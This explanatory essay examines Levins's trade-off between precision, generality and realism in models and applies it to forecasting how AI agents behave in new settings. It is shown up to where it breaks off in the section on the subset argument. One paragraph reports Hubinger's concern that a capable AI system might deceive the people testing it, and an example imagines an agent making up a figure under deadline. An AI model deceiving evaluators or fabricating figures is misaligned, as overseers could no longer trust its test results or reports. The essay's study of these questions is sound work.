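# Precision and Generality in Scientific Prediction, and the Problem of Predicting New AI Systems

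## The question and the terms it needs

The trade-off between precision and generality is a claim in the philosophy of science that increasing either one in a model limits how much of the other the model can have. On this view, a scientist can build a model that is exact about a few cases or one that covers many cases loosely. The debate goes back to Richard Levins. His paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together. Biologists and philosophers have disputed the claim since. More recently it has entered discussions of artificial intelligence, where developers and governments want to know how a system will behave in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

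### Three forecasts about one agent

Suppose a shipping company is about to use an AI agent in its accounts office. An agent here is a language model connected to email, spreadsheets and other software so that it can carry out a job over many steps. The developer has tested it at a different firm on a single job, copying supplier invoices into a ledger, and it got 100 of the 5,000 invoices wrong. Three people forecast how well it will do at the shipping company.

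Ines predicts that a new AI system will get 2% of supplier invoices wrong. Tom predicts that it will fail more often at long tasks than at short ones in every kind of office work. Ruth predicts that it will fail at 2% of office tasks of any kind.

Ines has been precise about one task, Tom has been general and loose, and Ruth has been both precise and general. Precision is how narrowly someone specifies a prediction, whether or not it is correct, and accuracy is how close the prediction comes to what happens. If the agent gets 6% of the invoices wrong, Ines was precise but inaccurate, while a colleague who guessed "between 1% and 10%" was less precise but right. Ruth will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, since booking a flight and reconciling a year of accounts are unlikely to go wrong at the same rate. But she could still write her forecast down, so the trade-off, if there is one, must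 be a limit on how precise and general a prediction can be while also being right, or right for the right reasons.

The reasons are where realism comes in, meaning how faithfully a model represents the causes at work in the thing modelled. Ines simply counted mistakes. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Omar, looked at which invoices went wrong. Nine in ten were typed, and the agent failed on 1% of those; one in ten was handwritten, and it failed on 11% of those. His sum is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, the same figure as Ines's. At the old firm nobody could tell the two forecasts apart by their results. But half of the shipping company's invoices come from small hauliers who write them by hand. Omar redoes the sum, 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11%, and gets 6%. Ines, who has only her count, stays at 2%. (Omar could still be wrong. If the handwritten invoices failed because old suppliers have odd payment terms,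 and the handwriting merely came along with that, his new figure has no better footing than hers.)

Generality is how many systems or situations a model applies to. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) pointed out that a scientific generalisation may hold only for "most" tropical forests or the majority of beetles. He added that a model fits a situation if it can handle the properties somebody is interested in. Tom's forecast is general in this way. A few long jobs may go smoothly without refuting it, and it is no use to a manager who needs to know how many clerks to keep on.

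### Models, parameters and tests

A model, in the scientist's sense, is a simplified description of some system from which people can work out statements about it. Tom could turn his hunch into one:

failure rate = a + b × (number of steps in the job)

The letters a and b are parameters, which have no set values until someone estimates them from data. With the letters left in and b positive, the equation describes every agent whose failures rise in a straight line with the length of the job. With a = 0.5% and b = 0.1%, it describes one such line. In his 1993 reply, Levins likewise treats precision as a matter of degree. A diagram of what flows where is less precise than an equation with letters, which is less precise than an equation with numbers. A domain is the setting the data come from. The first firm's invoices are one domain and the shipping company's are another.

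AI researchers also use "model" for the AI system itself. A language model is a neural network, in effect an equation with billions of parameters or more. To train it, developers feed it text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a vast quantity of text, then train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. People have to forecast what the finished system will do in an accounts office because no programmer writes that out during this process.

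An evaluation is a test of the finished system under chosen conditions. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the design of an evaluation into deciding what to measure, how to measure it, and what the results mean. Most of the difficulty in forecasting is in the last step. For example, we may observe that the agent got 100 invoices wrong at one firm, but to infer that it will get 2% wrong at the shipping company, we need a further assumption about how alike the two firms are.

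It also matters whether the test is about capability or conduct, because a forecaster can know a lot about one and little about the other. Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, such as reading a handwritten total. Conduct is what it tends to do when it could take several actions. For example, an agent that can't read a total and has ten minutes until a deadline might ask a clerk or make up a figure.

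### When the data change

Statisticians call the whole range of cases that a setting produces, together with how often each occurs, a distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it later meets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes P for the distribution in training and Q for the one in use, and notes that a shift adds a term to the error beyond the usual one for having a limited sample. The same bookkeeping works for a test result, with P as the distribution that supplied the test cases:

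error under Q = measured error + (error under P − measured error) + (error under Q − error under P)

The first bracket is the luck of the sample. With 100 mistakes in 5,000 invoices, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. With 50,000 invoices and the same error rate, it narrows to about 1.9% to 2.1%. The second bracket is the shift, which in the example is four percentage points, ten times Ines's original sampling margin. Testing more invoices from the old firm would not shrink the shift. It would only make her estimate of the old firm's error rate more precise.

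*From Approximation to Emergence* lists the common names for different kinds of shift. Omar's case is a subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same, as when invoices arrive in an unfamiliar layout but need the same entries. Under concept shift, that relation itself changes. If the shipping company starts booking fuel to a different account, an invoice that looks exactly like last year's needs a different entry, and nothing on the page shows the change.

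These things also happen to real systems. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions medical models that are moved from one hospital to another, and language models that are used with new laws, tools and users. A survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), reports that language models can do worse when the language, the subject or the task changes, and that performance can drop abruptly when the change is severe, such as a switch to highly specialised jargon. One of its examples is a simple case of concept shift, in which a word that used to be an insult becomes slang for something good, and a system that learned the old association misreads the mood of the sentence.

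### New cases and new kinds

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases in the data used to build or test a model. Such cases are hard to identify for large commercial language models, which have trained on so much of the internet that nobody can be nearly certain what they have not seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with an artificial setup. Its experimenters trained a small language model from scratch, character by character, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 had written and that should contain no typos. They then put typos into a chosen share of the words, and could be nearly certain that the model had never seen one before.

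Still, a new case of a known kind differs from a situation of a kind never observed. Invoice number 5,001 from the old firm is new, but it comes from the same stream as the other 5,000, so a forecaster can use the sampling margin to judge roughly what to expect. Suppose instead that late one evening the agent gets a message, apparently from the finance director, asking it to change a supplier's bank details. If no test contained anything like this, the forecaster has no failure rate to carry over and must base any prediction on some idea of why the agent acts as it does.

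Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) made this distinction in an experiment in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick up a rule from examples. Each rule was a set of ten weights for summing ten input numbers. They gave the network up to 50 input-output pairs that followed a rule, and it had to predict the output for another input. Each rule can be represented as a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, and they took the training rules only from a cap around one pole. They trained twelve networks on caps of increasing width, from a half-angle of 15° to 180°, which covers the whole sphere.

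Networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new rules from inside the cap and worse on rules from outside it. Above about 120°, the networks did about equally well across the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, this threshold rose to about 135°. One advantage of narrow training was that networks given only a few examples of a rule from their own cap beat ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method for this problem.

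Both sorts of network handled new rules from inside their own caps, so an evaluator who tested only there would have seen good results from each and could not have told which network would handle rules from outside its cap. Forecasting how an agent will do at office work is harder. In the experiment, every rule, inside the cap or out, was a weighted sum, and the researchers knew the entire sphere of possible rules. No one has a map like that for office work, so no one can say how much of it the tests have covered. It isn't even obvious what counts as a kind of task. Whether a handwritten invoice in Portuguese is one more invoice or something new depends on what makes the agent fail, and a forecaster who has only a count doesn't know that.

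### How the question reached AI

In March 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a post on an online forum, argued that behavioural tests are a reasonable way to assess what an AI system can do but a poor way to establish that it is safe, because a capable system might be deceiving whoever runs the tests. He wanted standards that would also check whether developers understand what sort of system they have built and why they got it. (He considered measuring that understanding by how well developers predict a system's behaviour in advance, and had doubts about it.)

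One reply came from Peter S. Park, who had worked on complex systems in biology and the social sciences. He recast Hubinger's contrast between behaviour and understanding as one between findings without a theory and theories, and was pessimistic about both. Findings without a theory are brittle, he wrote, because it is unclear in which settings they will replicate. Theories at least let people attempt predictions beyond the data, but they can always fail, "especially in the complex sciences". He said that theories used in this way commonly face a trade-off between precision and generality. He cited Levins (as "Levin") as having shown that, of generality, precision and realism, a theory "can only simultaneously achieve two".

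That is stronger than what Levins wrote. Levins denied that a manageable model could *maximise* all three, and in 1993 he added that he had never claimed they couldn't increase together. The difference matters for forecasting AI systems. On Park's version, a theory of AI agents that is precise and realistic has to give up generality, so there is little point in trying for all three. On Levins's version, a theory might have a fair amount of each, and we would need to find out how much.

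A year earlier, in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Park had argued that AI agents in complex environments are probably computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to learn what they will do is to run them in the exact environment in question. He thought coarse models built on sound first principles could still make predictions that hold up in new settings, but only ones of limited scope. Most of these predict the direction of a change, for example that voter turnout rises in a national crisis, but not its size. He allowed rare exceptions, such as Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, which predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have equal numbers of male and female offspring. This prediction is very precise and covers a huge range of species, but Park answered that it concerns only one trait among countless others. That seems fair,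 but it means that generality over systems is distinct from coverage of their properties, and a theory might have much of one and little of the other.

A coarse prediction can also be the one people need. A reader objected to Park's post by pointing out that nobody can tell which moves AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, will make without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, a manager at the shipping company might give up all the exact failure rates to know reliably whether the agent will ever send money to a stranger.

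This exchange raises two questions. The first is whether the trade-off between precision and generality is real and, if so, whether it follows from logic, from the limits of the people who build models, or from the particular systems they study. The second is whether the trade-off is what makes new AI systems hard to predict. The irreducibility Park argues from would make them hard to predict even if precision and generality never conflicted, and so would a lack of data from the new setting. For example, if Ines had given up some precision and forecast "between 1% and 3%", she would still have been wrong, because the actual figure was 6%.

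## Levins's claim that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision

In the 1960s, biologists studied wild populations with two separate bodies of mathematics. Population geneticists tracked how common each gene variant was, one species at a time, and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary and followed several species at once, but treated all members of a species as genetically alike. Levins thought biologists had to combine the two, because evidence was growing that species evolve on much the same timescale as their numbers rise and fall. Insects, for example, can become resistant to a pesticide within the span of a population study. Levins arrived at his three-way trade-off by asking what a model that included all these factors would look like.

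### Why a complete model fails

Levins first considered a model that included everything. This "naive, brute force approach" would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change along several dimensions at once, such as time and age. Scientists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations and compare the results with nature. Some of his colleagues hoped to do something like this. Orzack and McLoone (2019) write in *Modeling in Biology* that Levins was partly arguing against the view that ecologists should understand whole ecosystems through data analysis and computer simulation.

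One obstacle was measuring the parameters. A model of twenty species that can all affect one another and themselves needs 20 × 20 = 400 interaction strengths, even without genes or weather. Levins wrote that biologists had only vaguely defined some of the parameters, and that many would each take a lifetime to measure. Another obstacle was that the equations had no exact solution, and even good computers in 1966 could not solve them.

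His last reason would apply even with a perfect computer: the solution "would have no meaning for us". He expected it to consist of quotients of sums of products of parameters. Two competing species are enough to show what he meant. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are the numbers that each species would reach alone, a₁ is how strongly the second species holds back the first, and a₂ is the reverse. In the standard model of competition, if the two can live together, the first species settles at

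(K₁ − a₁K₂) / (1 − a₁a₂)

A biologist can still make sense of this, but with 20 species the denominator alone has 20 factorial terms, or about 2.4 billion billion, and nobody could tell from it why one species was rare.

So scientists have to simplify, and Levins thought that the legitimacy of a simplification depends partly on the question being asked. J. B. S. Haldane, R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, who founded population genetics, all knew that environments change but left this out of their models. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between those of a constant 0.001 and a constant 0.01, so the variation didn't matter for their question. Environmental change did matter for Levins's question, which was how species adapt to environments that vary.

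### What each strategy gives up

Levins wrote that manageable models that maximise generality, realism and precision would be desirable, but that "this cannot be done." He saw biologists coping with this limit in three ways.

Fishery biologists gave up generality, as did C. S. Holling, who studied how small mammals prey on the European pine sawfly. They kept only the parameters that matter for their own animal in the short term, measured them fairly accurately and used a computer to calculate the results. This gave them precise, testable predictions about one particular situation.

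Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They worked from very general equations, such as Vito Volterra's for x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here the prey multiply at rate a, the predators die off at rate d, and the two meet in proportion to xy. The equations have exact consequences. For example, the number of prey averages d/c over a full cycle of boom and bust, whatever numbers the two species started with. But the equations leave out time lags, the animals' physical condition and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. Levins reported that these researchers saw their equations as something like a physicist's frictionless surface. They hoped that many of the errors would cancel, and that they could learn what to add next from where nature departed from the equations.

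Levins and his collaborator Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only the direction in which a curve slopes or bends, and often they just drew it. Their predictions were comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species, or between island and mainland animals. (Tom's forecast that an AI agent will fail more often at long jobs than at short ones is also a comparison.) Levins preferred this approach because he cared about qualitative results in the long run, and thought quantitative ones mattered only for testing hypotheses.

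### Robust and fragile results

Even a loosely drawn curve involves some artificial assumptions, and a conclusion might come from those rather than from the biology. Levins compared this to examining a map under a microscope, which shows the fibres of the paper but nothing about the land. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem. People still quote his summary of the idea, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

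Levins's main example is niche breadth, the range of conditions in which a species does well. The theorem is that an uncertain environment favours broad niches, while a varied but certain one favours specialists. The first of his three models has two kinds of conditions and can be illustrated with invented numbers.

Suppose an insect has three types: a wet type, which multiplies by 3 in a wet year and by 0.2 in a dry one; a dry type, which does the reverse; and an intermediate type, which multiplies by 1.2 in either. Six years in ten are wet. Over ten years, a population of wet types multiplies by 3⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 1.2, and a population of intermediates by about 6. A population that is half wet types and half dry types every year has the broad niche. It multiplies by 1.6 a year whatever the weather, so over ten years it grows the most, by a factor of about 110.

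Now suppose that every year is the same, and that wet and dry conditions are small patches, six in ten of them wet, which every insect crosses. Growth then depends on the ordinary average. The wet type multiplies by 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88 a year, against 1.6 for the mixture and 1.2 for the intermediates, so the specialist wins. (Both results need conditions that differ by more than one insect can tolerate. If intermediates could multiply by 2 in either condition, they would beat everyone else in both cases.)

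In Levins's second model, conditions form a continuous range, and the species has a fixed total fitness to spread over them. When conditions vary over time, the best spread matches how often each condition occurs, so a more variable environment again means a broader niche. When conditions vary in small patches, the species does best by putting all its fitness into the most common condition.

He noticed that these two models share a weakness. Both show what would be best for the population, but not whether heredity would let it get there. In the insect example, nothing guarantees that the population will stay half and half. His third model therefore uses a single gene with two variants, so that the rules of inheritance restrict which mixtures are possible. It led to the same broad conclusion.

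For contrast, Levins took a result that is not robust: that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. He wrote that it follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when uncrowded and K is the number that the environment can support, which varies. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had found the same thing in a Volterra system with many species and no K. But Levins traced both findings to one feature of the equations. A high r makes a population recover faster when it is too small, and also makes it crash faster when it is too large. Nobody meant r to include the speed of a crash, and in real animals the two may not go together.

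He then added a term, −px, for predators from outside that take a share p of the population per unit of time. With K constant, the population settles where growth balances predation:

r(K − x)/K = p, so x = K(1 − p/r)

If K is 1,000 and p is 0.2, the population settles at 600 when r is 0.5 and at 800 when r is 1. Faster growth now goes with a larger population, which reverses the original claim. The claim also depends on how K varies. If K keeps switching between 500 and 1,500, with half its time at each, a population that grows fast enough to keep up will average about 1,000, while one much too slow to keep up will hover around 750. Here faster growth gives the larger average even without predators. Levins called the theorem interesting but fragile, and said that biologists could not assert it as a fact about nature.

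### Sufficient parameters and what they lose

Levins thought a model with a handful of quantities could stand in for one with a thousand by using what he called sufficient parameters. He took the name from statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown. For example, to judge whether a coin is biased, we need only the number of heads in 100 tosses, not their order. A sufficient parameter describes a system at one level, such as a community of species, and keeps most of the important information from many more quantities at the level below. Fitness is a sufficient parameter because geneticists can follow a gene's spread if they know how well its carriers survive and reproduce, without knowing the physiology behind it.

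The work on niches produced another. Changeable weather, patchy habitats, low productivity and ways of hunting could all have similar effects on niche breadth, and Levins concluded that they did so by making the environment more uncertain. So "uncertainty" could replace all of them in a model.

Scientists have some freedom in how they define such quantities. Levins gave two formulas for niche breadth, both of which equal N for a species that uses N resources equally. He applied them to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico in 1962. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species he labelled X6 by one formula (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one by the other (10.5 against 12.0). He thought that neither formula was the true one, and that biologists should report both until they knew which led to better predictions.

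This simplicity makes general models imprecise in three ways. They leave out factors that have small effects, or large effects only in rare cases. They don't specify the exact form of their mathematical functions. And their sufficient parameters lose information, because many different causes can produce the same value. For example, someone who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell whether it is changeable, patchy or poor. Leaving out rare factors matters most when predicting a new situation, because what was rare in the old one may be common in the new one, like the handwritten invoices at the shipping company.

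Levins proposed recovering the lost detail with additional models that explain how weather and habitat produce uncertainty. He thought a satisfactory theory was usually a cluster of models. Some are alternatives, which scientists compare to find robust results. Some deal with different aspects of the same problem. Others are nested, so that one model explains a quantity that the model above it takes as given.

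### Whether the three properties conflict

The best-known criticism came from the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. Their paper, *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), defined generality, realism and precision, which Levins had not done. Plutynski (2006) quotes these definitions in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems. It is more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it generates point predictions, meaning single values rather than ranges or directions.

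With these definitions, it is easy to find a change to a model that costs nothing. They compared two equations for the growth of a population of N animals:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

In the second equation, a negative α means that crowding slows growth. Setting α to zero gives the first equation, so the second is more general, covering every population the first covers and others as well. It is also more realistic, because it includes one more real cause. The two are equally precise, because the second also gives numerical predictions once r and α have values.

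Levins objected in the same year that zero is just another number in mathematics but not in biology. If r is 0.1 and α is −0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000. If α is −0.000001, it levels off at 100,000. If α is exactly zero, it grows for ever. Biologists therefore test whether α differs significantly from zero, which means deciding between two models, and don't bother to test whether it differs from, say, −0.017. Levins describes their practice fairly, but his objection doesn't show that the second equation covers fewer populations than Orzack and Sober said. It shows that every added factor makes more work, because somebody has to look for it, measure it and perhaps rule it out.

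He had a better argument against measuring realism by counting variables. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is general and realistic. Suppose a scientist replaces that variable with two, zinc and magnesium. The new model has more variables that are known to have an effect, but it implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter, which is badly wrong.

Levins's main reply was that increasing the three properties is different from maximising them. He imagined all the models available at a given time as points filling a region of a chart, with two of the properties, such as generality and realism, as its axes. A poor model near the origin can improve on both. Closer to the edge of the region, only small joint improvements are possible, and on the edge itself any gain in one property means a loss in the other. He said Orzack and Sober's examples were models that hadn't reached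 the edge. There would be no trade-off if the region were rectangular, because a model at one corner would be best on both properties, but he thought that anyone who believed biology was like that had to prove it.

This rescues the claim but leaves it without much content. Levins wrote that in 1966 it had seemed "obvious to the point of triviality", because a maximum under constraints can't be higher than one without them. His chart also gives scientists no way to tell how near the edge a particular model is, so anyone whose model is still poor learns only that the trade-off will matter at some point.

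Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, argued that Orzack and Sober's criticism did not address Levins's thesis, which was about the practice of building models and not just their formal properties. On this view, the trade-off arises because biological systems are complex and the people who study them have severe limitations. Plutynski agrees that Levins meant the claim as a pragmatic one, not a logical one. This fits Levins's three reasons for rejecting the complete model, which all concern what people can measure, compute and understand.

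But then the limits should loosen as instruments and computers improve, and Orzack and McLoone argue that they have. For some models, biologists now have enough data to estimate every parameter, and some of the equations can be solved exactly or approximated well. One model of how immune cells respond to a signal includes hundreds of reaction steps taken from experiments. In another study, ecologists used three kinds of machine learning to find out why the number of fish species varies among more than 8,000 Canadian lakes, and all three methods linked the variation to rainfall and snowfall, shoreline length and lake area. Orzack and McLoone accept that Levins's obstacles can arise, but they object that he treated them as certain, gave no idea of how often they occur, and didn't mention that his own kind of model can run into them too.

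This seems right about measurement and computing power. It is a weaker answer to his worry about meaning, since somebody still has to work out why a computer's solution to 100 equations came out as it did. Large models also have a problem that faster computers don't remove. Levins pointed out in 1993 that added complexity often makes a model's results more sensitive to its parameters, so predictions can get worse even if scientists measure each new parameter as well as the old ones. He said that the very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy built by then had not been conspicuously more precise in their predictions than simpler ones. The fish study is also limited to lakes in Canada, though it covers a great many of them.

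Orzack and Sober also worried that Levins made the choice between models a matter of taste. If some scientists want precision and others want generality, each group can judge its models by its own standards, and nobody has to decide which model is better. Plutynski agrees that this would be a good reason to reject Levins's view, but she doesn't think he made the choice a matter of taste. She reads him as saying that scientists need different kinds of model for different questions and at different stages of testing a theory.

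Her example is a calculation that the geneticist Motoo Kimura made in 1968. In a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, there are 2N copies. If a copy mutates at rate u per generation, and the mutations are neutral (they do neither harm nor good), then 2Nu new ones appear in each generation. The chance that a neutral mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is equal to its starting share, 1/(2N). The rate at which neutral mutations take over is therefore

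2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

Population size cancels out, so the answer is the same for a thousand animals as for a million. The result is general and precise, but it rests on assumptions that are almost never strictly true, for example that mutations are perfectly neutral.

Biologists use it anyway, as a baseline. In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman studied one gene in closely related species of fruit fly. They counted the DNA changes that alter the gene's protein and the "silent" ones that don't. If all the changes were neutral, the ratio of the two should be the same for differences between species as for variation within them. They found more protein-altering differences between the species than this ratio predicted, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of them. The unrealistic assumption didn't undermine their conclusion because they were looking for departures from it.

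### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Orzack and Sober also attacked Levins's "independent lies". If we know that one of several models is true, and all of them imply some result R, then R must be true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove R. Levins says that his models are lies, so this objection seems to apply to them.

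Levins replied that a model is usually partly true. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs between them. In the niche example, the core is roughly that fitness depends on conditions and that growth multiplies from year to year. The variable parts include the two kinds of weather, the fixed total of fitness and the single gene. If C with V₁ implies a result R, C with V₂ implies R, and so on through every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If the alternatives cover a wide range but not everything, he claimed only that C usually implies R.

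That answers the logical objection, but it proves less than the slogan about truth suggests. We can infer R from "C implies R" only if C is true, and checking more models can't show that it is. Levins agreed that scientists also need observation, first to choose the core and then to test its predictions. Plutynski, drawing on the philosopher Michael Weisberg, says that these observations confirm robust theorems indirectly or partially. She adds that scientists would not "stake their careers" on such a theorem, though it is often the best they can get when a system has many interacting causes.

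Some defenders have gone further and argued that agreement among models makes a result more probable, much as agreement among witnesses does. Witnesses are most useful when they make their mistakes independently, and a short calculation shows how much their usefulness depends on that independence.

Suppose R has a 50% chance of being true before anyone builds a model. Each model gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the models err independently. If three models all give R, its probability rises to

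0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

Now suppose the models share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every model will give R whether or not R is true. The chance that three models agree on R is 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 = 0.561 if R is true, and 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 = 0.107 if it isn't. The probability of R given their agreement is 0.561 / (0.561 + 0.107), or about 84%.

| Number of models, all giving R | Probability of R if errors are independent | Probability of R with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
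|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 66% |

The last row may look like a mistake. But ten models that are each wrong a fifth of the time should rarely be unanimous. Even when R is true, they would all get it right only about 11% of the time. When all ten agree, then, a shared flaw becomes a likely explanation, and adding more models pushes the probability of R back towards the 50% it started from. (This is an extreme sort of flaw. One that only nudged the models towards R would do less damage.)

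Levins deliberately gave his models a shared core, so their agreement is weak evidence for anything that depends on whether the core is true. Comparing the models is more useful for finding out which assumption is responsible for a result. To get evidence for R itself from agreement, scientists would want models with different cores.

Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can confirm a model's conclusion. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris counts Weisberg, Elisabeth Lloyd, and Kuorikoski and colleagues among those who think it can, and Nancy Cartwright, Orzack and Sober among those who don't. Harris sides with the doubters about an argument Kuorikoski and colleagues made in 2010, which relied on a kind of probabilistic independence between models. Harris argues that real models can't have this independence, and finds that the argument still fails in most if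 not all cases with a weaker, more plausible notion of independence.

In practice, this matters most in climate science, because policy depends on what dozens of models have in common. The models all predict that more greenhouse gas will warm the planet. But they aren't independent, because research centres borrow code from one another and all have to approximate clouds, which are too small for the models' grids. Twenty models that give the same figure may therefore amount to far fewer separate estimates. The basic conclusion doesn't rest on the number of models, because physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, which is direct evidence for the core that the models share. The models' agreement shows that warming follows from this core under many different treatments of oceans, ice and clouds. It is much weaker support for a precise number, which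 may depend on a similar approximation in all the models.

Many biologists have stopped looking for robust results. Orzack and McLoone report that, with so much data available, biologists increasingly want a model that fits the particular system they are studying and don't expect its predictions to match those of other models. In Levins's terms, they have given up generality, though in fields such as cell biology they still expect their findings to hold for many other organisms.

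### How "pick two" departs from Levins's text

Readers often take Levins to have shown that a model can have any two of generality, realism and precision, as Park did in his comment on AI systems. Levins's wording in the 1966 paper is partly responsible. He numbers three strategies, says that each "sacrifices" one property to the other two, and calls the conflicts "irreconcilable". Orzack and McLoone read him as saying that a gain in two properties requires some loss of the third. They contrast this with a 1964 paper in which Holling, Levins's example of someone who gave up generality, held that no such loss is necessary.

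"Pick two" is too pessimistic about a model that hasn't reached the limit of Levins's trade-off, because such a model can still improve in one property without losing any of another. It is also too optimistic, because Levins's argument doesn't show that a scientist who gives up one property will get the other two. Levins said in 1993 that he hadn't meant his list of strategies to be complete, and that he had left out those that give up two properties for the third.

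He also did not think that a model has a fixed score on each property. The equation dN/dt = rN is very unrealistic as a general account of how populations grow, since no population grows for ever. But bacteriologists have used it to tell species apart by applying it only to the phase when a culture is growing exponentially, where it is realistic and precise. The equation is the same in both uses, but the range of situations it is applied to is different.

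Even so, the three-way classification has had most of the attention. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, an essay on Levins's thought, argues that both critics and defenders have focused on it and neglected robustness, which was just as central to him. Biologists who cite the 1966 paper often do so only to say that their own model is of the kind Levins preferred. Orzack and McLoone found about 20,800 articles from 2017 with "biology" and "modeling" in the title or abstract, but only 78 of them cited the paper.

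Levins described actual research as a zigzag: a scientist models one lake in great detail, then removes detail to see whether the result holds for other lakes, then puts some of it back. This is good advice whether or not the trade-off is strict. But Levins did not prove that any two of the three properties must conflict. Later philosophers attempted a proof for precision and generality.

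## Why a more precise description covers fewer cases

In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, the philosophers of science Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) proved that narrowing a parameter in a model shrinks the range of possible systems the model covers. Their proof concerns precision and generality, not realism. It is also a weaker claim than "pick two", because it compares a description only with a more precise version of the same description.

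### What counts as a trade-off

They first distinguished three relations that people call trade-offs. In a strict trade-off, raising either property always lowers the other. For example, someone who spends their whole wage on rent and food can spend more on one only by spending less on the other. In an increase trade-off, the two properties can't both rise at once, but one may rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, no model can have both properties at their maximum, as on Levins's 1993 chart.

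Their measure of precision applies to a model description, the equation or statement that picks out one model or a set of models. Suppose that a population of moths multiplies by a factor R every year. The description "R = 1.5 ± 0.1" picks out a set of models, one for each value from 1.4 to 1.6. If δ is the uncertainty on either side, the precision of the parameter is

1/(2δ)

So R = 1.5 ± 0.1 has a precision of 1/0.2 = 5, and R = 1.50 ± 0.01 has a precision of 50. These are precisions of a model input, whereas Orzack and Sober's definition concerned the model's predictions. The precision of an input and that of the resulting prediction can differ greatly. Over ten years, R = 1.5 ± 0.1 implies that the moths will multiply by between 29 and 110, while R = 1.50 ± 0.01 implies between 54 and 62.

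Generality also has two versions. A description can cover many actual targets, here the moth populations that exist, or many possible targets, which include any population that could exist without contradiction, such as one that multiplies by 1.4637 a year.

Possible targets, such as moths that nobody will ever find, matter because some models are only about possibilities. The philosopher Elliott-Graves, in *What are General Models About?*, discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard and each moves if too few of its neighbours are like it. Even if counters move only when fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, the board ends up with separate neighbourhoods. Schelling didn't base the model on any real city, but it shows one way segregation could come about. Possible targets also matter to anyone forecasting AI, because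 a system that nobody has built yet is only a possible target.

### The subset argument

The description R = 1.5 ± 0.1 includes every model that the narrower R = 1.50 ± 0.01 does, along with others such as R = 1.55. A description covers a population if at least one of its models fits that population. So the wider description covers every population that the narrower one covers.

For each value of R that a narrower description rules out, there is a possible population with exactly that value, which that description misses. Narrowing a description therefore always loses possible targets and never gains any, which makes the trade-off between precision and generality strict.

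When only actual targets count, the second half of the argument can fail. There may be no real population with any of the removed values, so narrowing the description might not reduce its generality. But narrowing still can't add a population, so precision and generality can't increase together, which makes this an increase trade-off.

Suppose that biologists have measured R in ten populations and found 1.42, 1.50, 1.505, 1.58, 1.97, 1.98, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.04.

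| Description | Precision | Actual populations covered |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1.5 ± 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| R = 1.50 ± 0.09 | 5.6 | 4 |
| R = 1.50 ± 0.01 | 50 | 2 |
| R = 2.00 ± 0.05 | 10 | 6 |

Narrowing the range from ±0.1 to ±0.09 excludes none of the ten actual populations, because none has a value between 1.40 and 1.41 or between 1.59 and 1.60. Narrowing it further to ±0.01 excludes two.

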